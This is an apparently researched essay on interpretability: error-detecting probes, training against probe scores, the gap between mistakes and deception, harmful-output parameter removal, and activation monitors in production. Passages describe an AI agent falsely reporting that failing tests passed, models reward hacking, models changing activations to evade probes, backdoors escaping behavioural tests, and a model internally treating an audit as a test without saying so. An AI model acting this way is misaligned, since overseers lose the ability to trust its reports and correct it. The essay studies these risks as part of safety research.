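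For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong answer the model produced, even though the model never produced the right one in 1,000 attempts. This is better evidence than the Blaenavon case because the probe compared the right answer with all the model's wrong ones. It still shows only recognition, since the researchers supplied the right answer.

The comparison also somewhat favours the probe because, as in Orgad's study, only the probe had labelled training data. This may account for part of the gap. The definition requires beating every possible output-based score, which nobody can check.

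Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3% with the same samples, so the probe missed nearly half of the correct answers it could have chosen.

Step-by-step reasoning may be an easier way to get at this knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25% to 33% when asked in different ways. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

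Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems visible only inside a model. This is plausible, so developers should probably let the model think for longer before they build a probe to choose among its answers. Longer thinking also works for closed models, whose activations outsiders can't read.

### Training on the detector's score

A detector can also help train the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post cites Orgad's study as evidence that models have internal signals about hallucinations but don't use them properly.

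*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and applies it to Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores contribute to the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for training the probes. Using Gemini for the rewards too would have cost an estimated $344,064 over the first 300 training steps, compared with $3,818 for the probes.

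The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which stops later sentences from building on earlier mistakes. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model, with the same detector and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Acting on the detector's output therefore produced roughly half of the full reduction before any training on the detector's score.

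The results also show again that developers can learn little from AUC. The probe that flags false claims had an AUC of 0.94 in validation. In use at a fixed threshold, 85% of its flags were right, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. So out of every 100 false claims, the model corrected about 12 and retracted about 20.

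A model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to fool it. A forum question titled *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this approach an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", because optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. If that happened here, the model would still make errors and the developer would have lost a way to find them.

As a defence, Goodfire runs the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model writes. Training can change the text but not how the frozen copy represents it. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath says that letting the training signal flow back through the probe would be an "extremely bad idea". The model could then change its activations to evade the probe.

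The defence worked in this experiment. Gemini's checks against the web showed that the model's corrections improved over training, and the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. But Prasad and colleagues rewarded good corrections and never trained directly against the probe that flags false claims, so their result is weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer penalised a model every time its error detector fired. They also accept that more optimisation might defeat the defence.

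One reply to the critics, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that such methods could help safety a lot and that only research can show whether they do. That seems right, and researchers can study the methods while keeping them out of the most capable models for now. McGrath says in the interview that developers should not yet use the technique to train a frontier model, and his colleague Dan Balsam would not recommend using it to make a model less deceptive. Goodfire could check the hallucination probes against web search, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a model has stopped being deceptive or only learned to hide it.

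## Whether internal error signals make AI safer

An error detector makes AI safer only if people make better decisions because of it. Orgad and colleagues apply that standard to all interpretability research in their 2026 position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They think the field has enough methods but lacks a way to tell which are useful.

### What counts as actionable

They call interpretability work actionable if its findings about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as safety or better performance. An action here means a decision people would not otherwise have made. For example, if hospital staff already check every AI answer about drug doses, an error detector is actionable only if it changes how they check.

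How actionable a finding is depends on concreteness, which is how precisely researchers specify the action, and validation, which is how much evidence they have that it works. Saying that a finding "could inform safety research" is low on both. Research like this can still prove useful later. A 2021 study led by Mor Geva, who co-wrote the position paper, described some of a model's layers as a kind of memory and recommended no particular action. Other researchers later used the idea to build methods for editing what a model has stored. The position paper cites Orgad's 2023 method for editing image generators as one example of work that is both concrete and validated.

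Orgad and colleagues give three reasons for the shortage of such work. First, researchers have little incentive to do it, since conferences accept papers for a new method alone and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Second, research methods are weak, with small models, simplified tasks and too few comparisons with ordinary alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability techniques. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Third, the techniques are hard to deploy because they take expertise and usually need access to a model's weights, which the developers of many leading models keep private.

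In the paper, Orgad and colleagues present error detection as a success, citing the hallucination study among works that help users decide when to trust an answer. They also suggest using error signals for routing, where a system either returns a model's answer or passes the question to another method. As evidence, they cite a routing system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost. But they acknowledge in the appendix that this system used a separate scoring function and did not read the model's internals. The result shows that routing can be valuable, but not whether a probe would do it better.

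A more direct use is in training. According to the appendix, Newman and colleagues (2025) reduced hallucinations by having a model generate answers, keeping those that agreed with its internal signals of truthfulness, and training on them.

### The checklist and the hallucination study

The position paper ends with a six-step checklist for researchers. The hallucination study partly meets this checklist, though Orgad and colleagues do not make the comparison themselves.

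| Step | How the hallucination study does |
|---|---|
| Define a clear goal | Met: the goal is to detect a model's errors |
| Identify the audience | Partly met: developers get code and some guidance, but the paper mainly addresses researchers |
| Propose concrete actions | Met: the appendix recommends responses to different patterns of error |
| Validate them empirically | Partly met: the researchers tested only resampling |
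| Evaluate in realistic settings | Mostly unmet: the models answer freely, but they have only 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Use actionable metrics | Partly met: the probe usually beats simple baselines, but it transfers poorly and no users tried it |

The study dates from 2024, and later work has filled some of its gaps. Obeso and colleagues, for example, tested probes on long answers from a much larger model. The lack of a trial with users matters more. Orgad and colleagues call such trials critical, because earlier research suggests that explanations do not reliably help people perform better. Warnings could also fail to help if people learn to ignore them, or if they stop checking answers without a warning.

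Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, makes the case for using decision theory here, which means asking how much a piece of information improves a decision. The invented detector from the discussion of false alarms shows why this helps. It flagged 230 of 1,000 answers, catching 40 of the 50 errors. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, and that an error nobody catches costs *c* minutes. The total costs are then:

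- Check nothing: 50*c*
- Check only flagged answers: 230 + 10*c*
- Check everything: 1,000

If an error loses 20 minutes, following the detector takes 430 minutes in total, while checking everything and checking nothing each take 1,000. If an error loses only 3 minutes, checking nothing takes the least time, and if it loses 200, checking everything does. The detector is worth following only when *c*, the time lost to an error, is between about 6 and 77 minutes, although its AUC is the same throughout. So a developer can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether a detector will help, and high stakes can be a reason to check everything instead of relying on one.

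### Will larger models stop hallucinating?

Detectors matter more if hallucination persists. Orgad and colleagues list it among the failures that persist or even get worse as models grow, and they take this as a sign that the problem is fundamental to how current models work.

They offer no measurements to support this. Tan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes supports the claim for errors that a model repeats every time, but not for scattered errors, which were rarer in larger models. Even if errors persist in larger models, that alone wouldn't show that the problem is fundamental, since models of different sizes may share training methods that reward guessing.

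### Errors and deception

Much of the concern about AI safety is that models will deceive people, which is a different problem from models making mistakes. For example, a coding agent might report that all its tests passed when two of them failed. It may have misread the test output, which would be a mistake. But if its internal state correctly registers the failures and it reports success because that earns a better score, the report is deceptive.

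The hallucination study covers the first case. Orgad and colleagues compared ordinary answers with an answer key and did not set up situations in which a model had a reason to deceive. A probe trained this way may well miss lies. If it relies on signs that the model is struggling to recall a fact, those signs may be missing when the model has the right answer and outputs something else. An agent could also deceive without saying anything false, by describing its work accurately but leaving out a forbidden action it took.

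The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and from the pursuit of a strategy that nobody approved. Researchers at Goodfire have trained probes specifically for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded instead of doing the task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Training probes for reward hacking is a more direct way to detect misconduct than relying on a detector of factual errors.

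In the position paper, Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish alignment (that an AI system pursues the goals people intend) without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. Tests of behaviour cover only some situations, and a model could contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that the tests never set off.

This is a good argument that behavioural tests are not enough, but it doesn't show that interpretability can supply what is missing. The authors concede that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. Probes are especially weak at this. They can give people something to investigate, but if a probe flags nothing, the model may be safe or the probe may have missed the problem.

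### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

In the April 2026 study of harmful content, Orgad and colleagues removed parts of models and observed what changed, rather than only reading internal signals. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

They began with a collection of harmful responses and gave each of a model's parameters a score:

score = W × (∂L/∂W)

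W is the parameter's value. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives the harmful response a high probability, and ∂L/∂W is how quickly L changes as W increases. The score estimates how setting the parameter to zero would affect the loss. For instance, if W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting W to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful response less likely. The researchers selected parameters with strongly negative scores, left out any that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

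Removing only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in the Llama model, sharply reduced harmful output, even in tests designed to overcome the models' refusals. Removing a random set of parameters did not have the same effect. Performance on general benchmarks mostly held up, with the largest drop in following instructions. However, the altered models also refused more harmless requests for financial advice.

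Removing parameters identified using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers conclude that different kinds of harmful response depend partly on the same parameters. The altered models could still mostly recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so the ability to produce harmful content seems partly separate from the ability to reason about it.

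The hallucination study found nearly the opposite pattern, with signals of correctness that carried over mainly between similar tasks. The two results are compatible, partly because they come from different kinds of test. A probe can miss a signal that the model shares across tasks, whereas removing parameters tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Removal can reveal that several tasks depend on the same parameters, even when much of the other computation differs. Orgad and colleagues say the parameters are necessary but not sufficient, since a model with only those parameters left doesn't work at all.

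Harmfulness may also be more unified than error. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of harmful request in similar ways, which could link those behaviours. Consistent with this, the parameters behind harmful responses were easier to separate in models with safety training than in those without it. But when the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, they could not separate it from the models' general abilities, so it is doubtful that anyone could remove a model's factual errors this way.

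Orgad told David Bau's research group in February 2026 that the explanation based on safety training was the "most shaky part" of the work, because it was hard to separate the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. The April paper describes its evidence for this explanation as strong but reports the same difficulty, so the explanation is still best treated as a likely hypothesis.

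A seminar attendee also said that some differences between the Llama and Qwen results could come from an inconsistent method, and suggested testing whole model families. Orgad agreed, and said that the experiments required a lot of compute. Orgad had not expected the effect to generalise so strongly across kinds of harm, since interventions rarely do, and was optimistic that it could lead to more robust safeguards.

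But neither Orgad nor the paper presented the method as a defence. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. Removing the harmful-response parameters also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers had to identify and remove a different set of parameters to reduce it.

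### How useful should interpretability have to be?

Bau has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree, but they want the field to track usefulness without requiring every project to be useful straight away. Orgad's work supports Bau's point, because the hallucination study began as an attempt to understand errors and other groups later used its findings to train models.

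Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind has gone further towards practical work. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now tries to solve specific problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress with experiments. The team's position is close to Orgad's, but its goal is narrower.

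Some researchers think safety is the only goal that should count. They worry that interpretability is "dual use", meaning the same insights could help companies build more powerful systems. An error detector, for example, could protect users and also make a product easier to sell. Orgad and colleagues answer that interpretability should serve human users, which includes both safety and performance. That explains why they value both, but it doesn't address the worry about speeding up AI development.

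Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are sceptical for a different reason. They doubt that researchers can reduce something as complex as a language model to mechanisms people can follow. This is a stronger objection to reverse-engineering than to error probes, which can be useful without explaining how the model reached its answer. Orgad and colleagues partly agree with the sceptics. They write that practitioners need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and that many lines of research don't have that evidence yet. They ask for patience because the field is young, which is reasonable as long as researchers keep comparing interpretability with the alternatives.

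### Monitors in production

By late 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability to monitor its models in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models fully to research that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less about how it reached an answer. This makes the case for examining activations stronger than it was when the hallucination study was done in 2024.

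Some newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this.

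These tools can detect problems that nobody thought to train a probe for. But the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so a plausible description may be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations. The team says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, and AISI warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. An imperfect monitor can still be useful as an additional check, because it may catch something that other safeguards miss. Another problem is that outside auditors and regulators usually can't read the models' activations, as Anthropic can, so they have to rely on what the company tells them.
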